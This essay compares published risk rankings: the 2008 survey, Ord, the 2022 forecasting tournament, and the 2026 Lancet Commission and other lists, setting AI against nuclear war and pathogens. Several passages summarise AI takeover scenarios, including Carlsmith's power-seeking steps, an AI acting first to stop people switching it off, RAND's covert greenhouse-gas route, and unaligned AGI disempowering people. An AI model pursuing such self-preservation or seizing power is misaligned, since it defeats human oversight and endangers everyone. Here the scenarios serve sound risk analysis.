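Most published estimates of catastrophic risk cover a single technology. If one team puts the risk from AI at 5% and another puts the risk from nuclear war at 1%, the gap may only mean that the first team is more pessimistic. A fair comparison requires asking the same people the same question about several technologies, and few researchers have done this.

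### Three sets of estimates

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom carried out an early, informal survey of this kind among participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. They reported the median answer for each danger and ignored blanks, although some participants may have left a blank to mean zero.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) cover existential catastrophe in general, not only extinction. He meant them only to show the right order of magnitude, so he asked readers not to treat them as precise (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*).

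The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a track record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Both groups first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. It defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

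| Estimate | Who answered | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction before 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 17% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters (88 on AI and nuclear war, over 70 on pathogens) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |
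| Tournament, 2022 | Experts (29 on AI, 13 on nuclear war, 7 on pathogens) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 6% |

AI ranks above nuclear war and engineered pathogens in every row, but its lead varies widely. Ord thought AI was 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought it was about five times as dangerous. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, states that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks and differ only on how large the risks are. They do roughly agree on the ratio of nuclear war to natural disasters, but not on the ratio of AI to nuclear war.

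Other people's estimates widen the range further. The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates for nuclear war that run from 0.005% to 1.58% over about a century, a roughly 300-fold difference. The range for biological threats is about as wide. For AI, Hadshar's list runs from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a 20,000-fold difference. The definitions vary, but not enough to explain a gap that large.

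These figures are best read as historical, because the tournament's forecasters stopped revising their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues) was published in 2025 but analyses the same 2022 forecasts.

Newer estimates that cover several risks are scarcer. In his lecture *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that since his book the risk from climate change had been falling, while the risk of nuclear war had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a later interview, still gives his estimate of the total risk as about one in six. The Metaculus forecasts of March 2026, in which AI accounts for most of the risk, are more recent but come from whoever chose to take part.

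### Where the order changes

The tournament's forecasters also answered questions about a lesser disaster, the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They gave forecasts to 2030 and 2050 as well as to 2100. The next table compares AI with nuclear war on each question.

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 10% die | AI 0.01%, nuclear 0.5% | AI 0.73%, nuclear 1.83% | AI 2.13%, nuclear 4% |
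| Superforecasters, extinction | AI 0.0001%, nuclear 0.001% | AI 0.03%, nuclear 0.01% | AI 0.38%, nuclear 0.074% |
| Experts, 10% die | AI 0.35%, nuclear 1% | AI 5%, nuclear 3.4% | AI 12%, nuclear 8% |
| Experts, extinction | AI 0.02%, nuclear 0.02% | AI 1.1%, nuclear 0.12% | AI 3%, nuclear 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill 10% of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. The experts put AI first on both questions for 2100, but put nuclear war first for a catastrophe by 2030.

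The 2008 survey had found the same reversal in ranking. Its participants gave nuclear wars a 10% chance of killing at least a billion people before 2100, compared with the 5% for superintelligent AI that Sotos borrowed, but they thought AI was much more likely than nuclear wars to cause extinction.

Dividing each extinction figure by the matching figure for 10% deaths helps explain the reversal. For the superforecasters, the ratio is about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear war and 1% for engineered pathogens. They seem to have thought that a nuclear war would almost always leave survivors, while an AI catastrophe might well leave none. These ratios are rough, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the other.

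The ranking of pathogens and nuclear war also depends on the group. The superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen (0.074% against 0.01%). The expert estimates were higher for pathogens (1%) than for nuclear war (0.55%), but seven specialists in biological risk gave the first figure and 13 nuclear specialists gave the second, so no single group produced that ranking. With only seven answers, the median for pathogens is just the fourth-highest answer. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that when the institute pooled all its experts, they put biological risk below both nuclear war and AI.

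So the experts' part of this reversal may only show that each group of specialists was alarmed by its own subject. The superforecasters' part is more reliable, because more than 70 of them answered both questions.

### Nuclear war: records and close calls

Forecasters often start with a base rate, how often something has happened before. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the tournament's teams put the base rate of a nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Other teams counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate tenfold or more.

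An event that has never happened can still be a risk. Some forecasters estimated an upper limit for that risk with statisticians' "rule of three". If an event hasn't happened in n years, one can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/n. For 77 years, that gives a limit of about 3.9% a year. A yearly risk at that limit would add up to about a 95% chance over the 78 years to 2100, so the absence of an event so far rules out very little.

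Other forecasters counted close calls, such as the Cuban missile crisis and false alarms, and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. If there were ten in 77 years, each with a 1% chance of ending in war, and they continued at the same rate, the probability of a war by 2100 would be about 10%. If each had a 10% chance, the probability would be about 64%. Historians can improve the count, although some incidents are probably still secret, but they can't measure how likely each incident was to end in war.

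A nuclear war would also have to be very large to kill a tenth of humanity. Forecasters thought this would take many weapons aimed at cities, or a severe nuclear winter. Some believed that a war between India and Pakistan could cause such a winter, and others doubted that even a global war would. When estimating the risk of extinction, the forecasters also considered people on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic, whom nobody would target.

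Experts put the chance of nuclear weapons killing 10% of humanity at twice the superforecasters' estimate, and the chance of their causing extinction at seven times the superforecasters' estimate. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. A better climate model could therefore change the extinction figure considerably, even if governments behaved the same way.

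### Pandemics: outbreaks and adjustments

Forecasters have more history to work with for natural disease. Williams reports that teams usually put the yearly chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1% to 0.5%, most often at 0.3% to 0.35%. Several teams noted that this implies a chance of roughly 20% to 24% by 2100.

They then adjusted that figure, mostly downwards, because vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance didn't exist during most of the outbreaks in the record. Faster travel and older populations, however, raise the risk. Judgement determined most of the result, since the superforecasters ended at 3.63%, about a sixth of the historical figure, and the biological experts at 8.14%, about a third of it or more.

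There is almost no historical record to draw on for engineered pathogens. Japan used biological weapons against China in the Second World War, but no known biological attack has killed 100,000 people. Forecasters disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently deadly virus and whether anyone who had one would use it. Some saw little reason for a state to choose a weapon it could not aim.

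Their answers are also hard to reconcile. The biological experts' median forecast was that no biological attack would kill 100,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks, counting those by states and other groups. Yet the experts thought extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 100 times as likely as the superforecasters did. These answers could still be consistent if the danger arrived after 2050 or came from one enormous attack. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall figures with their figures for particular routes to disaster, or that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

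The institute also collected forecasts of the largest pathogen disasters differently, using private surveys before and after the tournament because it feared that public discussion might give people dangerous ideas. Forecasters did not have to write down their reasons or defend them to a team for these questions, whereas they did for AI and nuclear war.

### AGI: arguments multiplied together

No record of AGI disasters exists, so forecasters have to build a probability from an argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in the most explicit way, for the period up to 2070. Hadshar lists the first four steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

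1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act effectively in the world (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause something like a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

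Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14%. Carlsmith added two more steps, that the systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity (40%) and that this is an existential catastrophe (95%), which lowered the estimate to 5%.

This method lets readers see which step they reject, but its result is very sensitive to small changes in the figures. Lowering each of the first four figures by ten percentage points would make their product about 6%, and raising each by ten points would make it about 25%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in the third step is 40% or 50%. Carlsmith later raised his final estimate from 5% to more than 10%.

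The tournament's teams argued over similar steps. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise, that an AI system would have little reason to pursue people in remote places, and that it might get its resources from space. More worried forecasters said a system might use pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and thought it might act first to stop people from switching it off.

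In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 therefore account for much of the superforecasters' low figure, but the experts' estimate was still six times as high when both groups assumed that it would.

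### Why errors do not cancel in a ratio

A comparison between two risks may be more reliable than the estimates behind it. If a forecaster doubles every risk out of pessimism, the ratio between any two is still correct. There is some evidence of this kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that people in the tournament who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war.

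But many errors affect only one risk. A mistake about soot changes the nuclear figure and leaves the AI figure alone, and a mistake about the date of AGI does the reverse. Dividing one uncertain number by another then adds the two uncertainties together. If errors are measured in powers of ten, their typical size in the ratio, σ, follows from this formula:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of the errors in the two estimates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of four and the errors are unrelated, the ratio is typically wrong by a factor of seven. When σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, the ratio is more reliable than either estimate only if ρ is above one half.

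The correlation the institute found doesn't settle whether ρ is that high. It shows that forecasters who are pessimistic about one risk tend to be pessimistic about others, but if they all overestimate the risk from AI for the same reason, comparing them with one another will not reveal the mistake.

The order of two risks can be more reliable than their exact ratio. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of four, and the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, estimates that make AI five times as dangerous as nuclear war would put the two in the right order about 80% of the time. For a hundredfold gap, as in Ord's figures, the order would be right about 99% of the time. If the typical error were a factor of 16, those chances would fall to about 66% and 88%. These figures assume that the estimates are not systematically too high or too low, and nobody knows whether that is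 true.

The wording of a question can also introduce error. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An institute staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it probably influenced experts and superforecasters less because they had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. The ranking of risks would stay the same if the effect changed every estimate by the same factor. But the factor may differ between risks, because someone who thinks in whole percentages can't easily record that one danger is 0.1% likely and another 0.01%.

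### How the near-term forecasts fared

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check the forecasts for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
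| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The follow-up is only weak evidence that the experts were right about AI and that their 3% should replace the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, where the experts made the larger errors. For example, superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have expected all technology to move faster, which happened to be correct for AI.

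The institute found no significant link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views on catastrophe by 2100. The most accurate quarter were not reliably more or less worried than the rest. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. Continuing a trend can't help much in predicting human extinction, because all the past data come from years in which humans survived.

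Superforecasters rated AI as less dangerous partly because they doubted that AGI would arrive, and AI has since advanced faster than they expected. This could change the ranking. They put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and if that figure doubled, it would exceed their figure for nuclear war. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI more than quadrupled. If their estimate for the deaths of a tenth of humanity rose similarly, AI would rank first for both levels of harm. This is an inference, because the institute didn't ask them how AGI by 2070 would change that second estimate. Faster progress on mathematics is also not itself evidence that a system would attack anyone.

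Forecasters can't be rewarded for accuracy about 2100 until 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 the institute paid people for predicting what other forecasters would say. Those who did this best were less worried about extinction from AI. The top fifth of superforecasters put its probability at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts at 0.24%. This may not mean the lower figures are better, because the superforecasters won mostly by predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

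Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) anticipated much of this difficulty before the tournament began. They wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good substitutes for the distant outcome are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock later analysed the tournament. Another set of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%.

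### Are such numbers worth having?

SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ten ways of estimating these probabilities in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020). They judged each method on its rigour, its treatment of uncertainty, how easily researchers could use it and how useful it was to policymakers. They found no single best method. They complained mainly that people kept quoting figures from badly executed studies when better methods existed.

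Seth Baum, a risk analyst at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied the same year in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. He largely accepted their review and added that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. Asking a group of people for their opinions takes an afternoon, for example, while building a detailed model of how a nuclear war might start takes years. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability. If a better system for detecting false alarms is cheap and clearly helps, a government can decide to install it whether the yearly risk of accidental war is 0.1% or 1%.

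Baum's point helps more with choices within a field than between fields. A funder choosing between work on false alarms and work on AI safety needs some view of how likely each disaster is. But knowing whether one is ten times as likely as the other may be enough, and a careful model of the specific grant may help more than another survey.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't restrict what people do on the basis of estimates of the chance of extinction from AI. They described three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents; calculating from a tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids; and personal judgement. They argued that extinction from AI has no similar past events and no tested theory, so the estimates rest on judgement alone.

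They also doubted that a good record on ordinary questions qualifies anyone to judge very rare events. Scoring rules hardly distinguish between small probabilities. Under one common rule, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the error. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance is penalised 0.0001, and one who gave it a 0.01% chance is penalised almost nothing. That difference is tiny on a scale that runs to 1, even though the first forecaster may have overstated the danger a hundredfold.

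A defender of the estimates can reply that governments cannot wait for better numbers. A minister who does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were small, and other people can at least dispute a stated figure. This is a good reason to publish estimates but a weaker reason to rely on them, because a minister can look for policies that make sense whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, the approach Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

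Their objection also applies to other threats. No nuclear war or engineered pandemic has come close to causing extinction, so those estimates also depend heavily on judgement. ÓhÉigeartaigh makes a similar point about the whole field, where experts must assess events that are extremely rare, entirely new, or caused by several interacting dangers. He cites critics who think Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is too high. If governments disregard the extinction figure for AI, they should disregard most of the others too. This would not move nuclear war or pathogens above AI, and governments would have to compare the threats by other criteria.

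### Whose judgement counts?

Estimates based on judgement depend on who is asked. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a narrow set of values, which they call the techno-utopian approach, dominates the study of existential risk. Supporters of this approach want technology to turn people into more capable beings, want to maximise total well-being, and give great weight to the very distant future.

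According to Cremer and Kemp, these values are built into the usual definition of existential risk. Under Bostrom's version, a billion years of peace and equality without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. They think most people would reject this. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers held that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, and total utilitarians are only some of that group.

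Their criticism affects Ord's estimates more than the tournament's. His 10% for AI includes futures where people survive but permanently lose their prospects, so it depends on what he thinks those prospects are worth. The tournament counted deaths, which people with different values can count the same way. This difference may explain part of the gap between Ord's AI figure and the others, and it is a reason not to rank them together.

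A related objection is that the tournament's experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the institute's announcement that quotes the full report. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The institute had recruited people partly because they studied existential risk, and Williams warns against treating its biological experts as typical of their field.

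Such selection could explain why the experts' estimates were higher. It explains less well why they ranked AI first among extinction risks, since superforecasters with few links to effective altruists did the same, by a similar margin over nuclear war. Earlier estimates may still have influenced the superforecasters. But Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, so the experts did not persuade the superforecasters to rank AI first.

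Cremer and Kemp want a more varied group of researchers and more public deliberation. Asking more people would not necessarily produce better probabilities, since educated members of the public were much less accurate than the tournament's forecasters on the short-term questions. But whether extinction is far worse than the death of a tenth of humanity is a question of values, on which superforecasters have no special authority. Whether AI or nuclear war ranks as the greater risk can depend on the answer.

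### Is extinction the wrong question?

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two longtime critics of apocalyptic environmental claims argue that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if some people survived. They urge readers to examine how each disaster would actually happen and to distrust seemingly precise numbers. They expect most new risks to resemble old ones, with remedies more readily available than either alarmists or their critics suppose.

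The essay criticises the RAND Corporation's 2025 study of how AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear weapons because there are too few usable warheads, but thought an AI system might secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to make the planet uninhabitable. The essay challenges the assumption that a system able to take over so much industry could not also make more warheads. One possible answer is that warheads require rare material that governments guard and inspectors track, while ordinary chemical plants can make such gases. Still, the example shows how much an extinction estimate can depend on assumptions about what a future machine could do unnoticed.

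If the essay is right about the standard, the figures to use are those for the death of 10% of humanity. On those figures, the superforecasters rank nuclear war first and AI second, well above engineered pathogens. The AI experts' median of 12% for AI is higher than any group's median for nuclear war, although some individuals gave nuclear war a higher figure. Using these figures therefore weakens the case for ranking AGI first, but it does not make AI a minor danger. Many of those AI catastrophes would presumably involve people misusing AI, which the essay considers the most obvious risk.

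### Can a ranking survive when the numbers do not?

Parts of the ranking are much more reliable than the numbers. Ord and both groups in the tournament thought human-made dangers were more likely than natural disasters to cause extinction. The superforecasters rated nuclear war 17 times as likely to cause extinction as asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes apart from disease. Those natural causes are also the best-documented dangers.

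AI also ranks above nuclear war for extinction in all three sets of estimates, made over 14 years by people who disagreed greatly about the size of both risks. That agreement is some evidence, but weaker than three independent measurements would be, because Bostrom helped to run the 2008 survey, Ord worked with him at Oxford, and many of the tournament's experts came from the same circles. The order also varies among individuals. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, found that nuclear war ranked above AI among the most optimistic forecasts above zero.

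The ranking of AI and nuclear war by their chance of killing a tenth of humanity is much less secure. It differs between the two groups and between periods, and a modest change in the expected date of AGI could reverse it. The ranking of nuclear war and engineered pathogens is weaker still, and anyone who uses the tournament's figures, as the panel convened by *The Lancet* has done, relies on a comparison based partly on estimates from seven people.

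People can also agree on where to spend without agreeing on the probabilities. The institute asked its forecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction from AI were about eight times apart. But when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, the superforecasters' final answers gave nuclear war the most and AI the second most. Hadshar suggests they thought AI safety was underfunded in 2022, not that it deserved the largest budget overall. Funders have since increased spending on AI safety several times over, so the forecasters' answer about the next $10,000 may be out of date.

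## Why do published risk lists place AI so differently?

Superforecasters and experts disagreed about AI even when they answered identical questions. The bodies that publish risk lists ask different questions, so their answers differ even more. In January 2026 the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting at Davos, published a survey in which AI ranked 30th of 33 risks for the next two years. In October a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named AI as one of only two threats that could end the human species this century. Both could be right, because the survey ranked risks over two years and the commission considered extinction over the century.

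### Seven lists

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. It compared 17 threats, from nuclear war to smoking, in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 people in business, government, universities and other organisations to score the severity of each risk over the next two and ten years. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, invited specialists to write about five dangers in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers six hazards and was written because the US Congress asked for such a study in a 2022 law.

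The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, the closest it has ever been. The 2025 edition of Britain's National Risk Register describes emergencies the government thinks the country should prepare for. The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

| List | Who judged | Period | Threshold | What "AI" covers | Where AI stands |
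|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Commission, 2026 | 35 commissioners, using health models and other people's forecasts | 2025–2100 | One billion DALYs | "Malicious use", including loss of control of AGI | One of two threats with "extinction potential", but behind at least three others on avoidable loss |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Invited specialists | No fixed period | Death of 10% of humanity | Military decision-making | One of five, unranked |
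| World Economic Forum, 2026 | More than 1,300 survey respondents | Two years and ten years | Harm to a significant share of the world's output, people or natural resources | Any harmful result of AI, with disinformation and cyber insecurity listed separately | 30th over two years, 5th over ten |
| RAND, 2024 | RAND researchers | Mainly the next decade | A serious worldwide setback to civilisation | A danger in itself and something that worsens other dangers | One of six, with no single ranking |
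| Doomsday Clock, 2026 | The *Bulletin*'s science and security board | No fixed period | Global catastrophe | Military use, disinformation and help with biological weapons | Part of one combined setting |
| National Risk Register, 2025 | British government departments | Two years for attacks, five for other emergencies | A serious emergency in Britain | Long-term effects of AI | Outside the main register, in a separate analysis of chronic risks |
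| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | People who chose to sign | None | Extinction | Anything by which AI causes extinction | Beside pandemics and nuclear war, unranked |

### From hundreds of candidates to 17

Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, chaired the Lancet Commission with Christopher Murray. Murray directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which estimates how much each disease harms people in 204 countries and territories. When the Commission began in December 2022, IHME (2022) listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, changing populations, high body mass index and drug-resistant infections among the threats the Commission would study. The list was open to additions, but it did not include AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks earlier.

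The commissioners considered hundreds of possible threats. According to Arab48's *من السمنة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), they selected threats based on the size of the expected harm, whether there was enough data to model it, and whether practical policies could prevent or reduce it. Only the first criterion measures how bad a threat is. Even a very large danger would fail at least one of the other two if nobody could model it or no government could do anything about it.

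A danger had to reach one billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100 to count as a "major catastrophic threat". COVID-19 caused roughly 500 million, so the threshold is about two such pandemics. Accounts of the report differ on which loss has to reach a billion. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Kanem as referring to the loss in the Commission's reference scenario, its forecast of the most likely future. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) describes it as avoidable loss. The two amounts can differ widely for a disease that kills many people whatever governments do.

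Besides AI and nuclear conflict, 15 threats passed:

- air pollution, climate change and drug-resistant infections
- natural pandemics, childhood malnutrition and the collapse of health aid
- conventional war, income inequality and low education
- obesity, high blood pressure, smoking and heavy drinking
- poor mental health and unhealthy ageing.

### What "avoidable" does to the order

For each threat, the Commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, and called the difference in DALYs the "amenable" burden. Suppose one disease would cause 10 billion DALYs in the worst future and 9 billion in the best, while another would cause 4 billion and 1 billion. The first disease is worse in both futures, but its amenable burden is only 1 billion DALYs, compared with 3 billion for the second, because policy can do more to reduce the second disease's burden.

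UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100* reports that Ibrahim Abubakar, an epidemiologist and member of the Commission, said it made this choice to show today's policymakers how much they could realistically change, not to frighten them. In terms of the three-factor formula, the measure combines importance with part of tractability. It leaves out how much the best future would cost to reach and how much the world already spends, so a funder cannot use it alone to choose the next grant.

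The figures below come from Infosalus' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). The last column gives each threat's place in what the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the "pyramid of threats". Dangers that could cause extinction are at the top of the pyramid.

| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, in billions of DALYs | Place in the pyramid |
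|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 | Middle |
| Low education | 16.1 | Middle |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | Middle |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 | Top |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | Top |
| Climate change | 1.89 | Middle |

The same commissioners, using the same period and meaning of "AI", therefore put AI above obesity on one measure and far below it on another. News reports mostly led with the pyramid. The journal's editorial said the aim was not to rank threats, but readers can be expected to rank them when given comparable numbers and a pyramid.

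CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* adds to the confusion by describing the loss from malicious AI as about the same as the loss from obesity, which doesn't fit the 23.1 billion that other reports give. Dockrill warns against adding the threats together, because the Commission calculated each one separately and the same person may be poor, badly educated and overweight.

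The Commission's figure for climate change is low partly because it excludes drought, displacement and effects on mental health. It compares warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C and counts direct harms that researchers can measure now, such as extreme heat and air pollution. If analysts could measure the excluded harms too, climate change would move up the table even if they found no new danger.

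### How extinction can count for less than obesity

The Commission multiplied the harm from AI and nuclear war by their probability, whereas obesity is already happening. This is why a threat to the whole species scored less than half as much as obesity.

A rough calculation shows how much the probability matters. The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict could avert about 133 million deaths as well as the 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 70 DALYs per death. At that rate, 8 billion deaths would amount to about 560 billion DALYs, more than twice the 246 billion that the Commission expects from all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100.

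The Commission had no past AI catastrophe to work from, so it used expert opinion and the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at about 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%. Multiplying 560 billion DALYs by these probabilities gives about 2.2 billion, slightly more than the figure for climate change, and about 17 billion, slightly more than the figure for low education. The Commission's 10.4 billion lies between the two. The two products are new calculations and leave out AI disasters with survivors, but they show that AI could take almost any place in the table depending on which forecast the Commission preferred.

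By the same arithmetic, the tournament's forecasts of extinction from nuclear war, 0.074% and 0.55%, would produce only about 0.4 billion and 3 billion DALYs. If the Commission's probabilities were similar, most of its 9.35 billion DALYs for nuclear conflict must come from wars that many people survive. Nuclear conflict would then keep at least two-thirds of its score even if extinction were ruled out, while AI might lose a much larger share of its score.

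Measuring only up to 2100 also limits how much extinction can count, because the total leaves out everyone born after that year. The minority who share Parfit's view that extinction is uniquely bad would say that the Commission has left out most of the loss, while others have less reason to object to a table that puts obesity first.

### Why asteroids and mirror life are missing

Kanem described the risk of extinction from AI and nuclear war as "non-zero", which is also true of asteroids and supervolcanoes. According to Anderson, the Commission accepted that these two natural hazards could in theory cause extinction but considered them too unlikely before 2100.

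That decision fits the Commission's threshold. The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction from natural causes other than disease was 17 times less likely than extinction from nuclear war. Multiplying their probability for natural causes by 560 billion gives around 25 million DALYs, a fortieth of the threshold. The Global Challenges Foundation has no such threshold and includes asteroids among its five dangers, as RAND does among its six. Neither disagrees with the Commission about how often asteroids hit the Earth, and planetary defence programmes can rely on a century of astronomy. Both gave asteroids a chapter because of the size of the possible disaster.

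The Commission's treatment of mirror life is harder to defend. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of an interview with the co-chair, says mirror life was "too early to include". Dockrill adds that nobody has made such an organism, so the Commission could not put a number on the harm. But the Commission included AGI that escapes control, which has not caused a catastrophe either. The main difference is that a tournament had asked dozens of people for the probability of an AI catastrophe, while nobody had collected comparable forecasts for mirror life. The missing estimate gives funders a reason to commission one and is not evidence that the danger is small.

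Engineered pathogens have no heading of their own among the 17. Natural pandemics have one, and biological weapons designed with AI come under malicious AI. A virus that a terrorist made without AI seems to have no place on the list, although several rankings from earlier decades put engineered diseases near the top.

### AGI under the heading of "malicious use"

The Commission's report includes AGI among the dangers of AI, although the names of its 17 threats might suggest that it considers only criminals using chatbots. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the report's account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. The account begins with biological weapons, autonomous nuclear weapons and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks, and ends with "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence".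 Such a system might adopt goals that lead it to disempower or eliminate people, especially if it gained access to financial networks or key infrastructure.

"Malicious" is a poor word for loss of control, because in a typical scenario nobody wants to hurt anyone. A government that took the heading literally would look for users who mean harm, and might overlook a well-intentioned company that trains a system it can't control.

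The "malicious use" heading also doesn't match the forecasts behind it. Tournament participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI in general, and their teams also argued about loss of control. The Commission's figure for malicious use therefore came partly from arguments about AI attacking without human instruction.

The line between AI risk and nuclear war is also unclear. The report mentions autonomous nuclear weapons under malicious AI, and "AI deployment of nuclear weapons" among the ways a nuclear conflict could start, so the same disaster appears under two headings.

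Other lists use "AI" to mean different things. The AI chapter in the Global Challenges Foundation's report is about the use of AI in military decisions, such as choosing targets or advising commanders in a crisis. It would not cover an AGI that escaped from a civilian laboratory, so it doesn't show how seriously the foundation takes AGI. The *Bulletin*'s board is also concerned about AI in the control of nuclear weapons, and asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss limits on it. The board treats AI partly as something that could make older dangers worse, as RAND does when it considers how AI could worsen the other hazards on its list.

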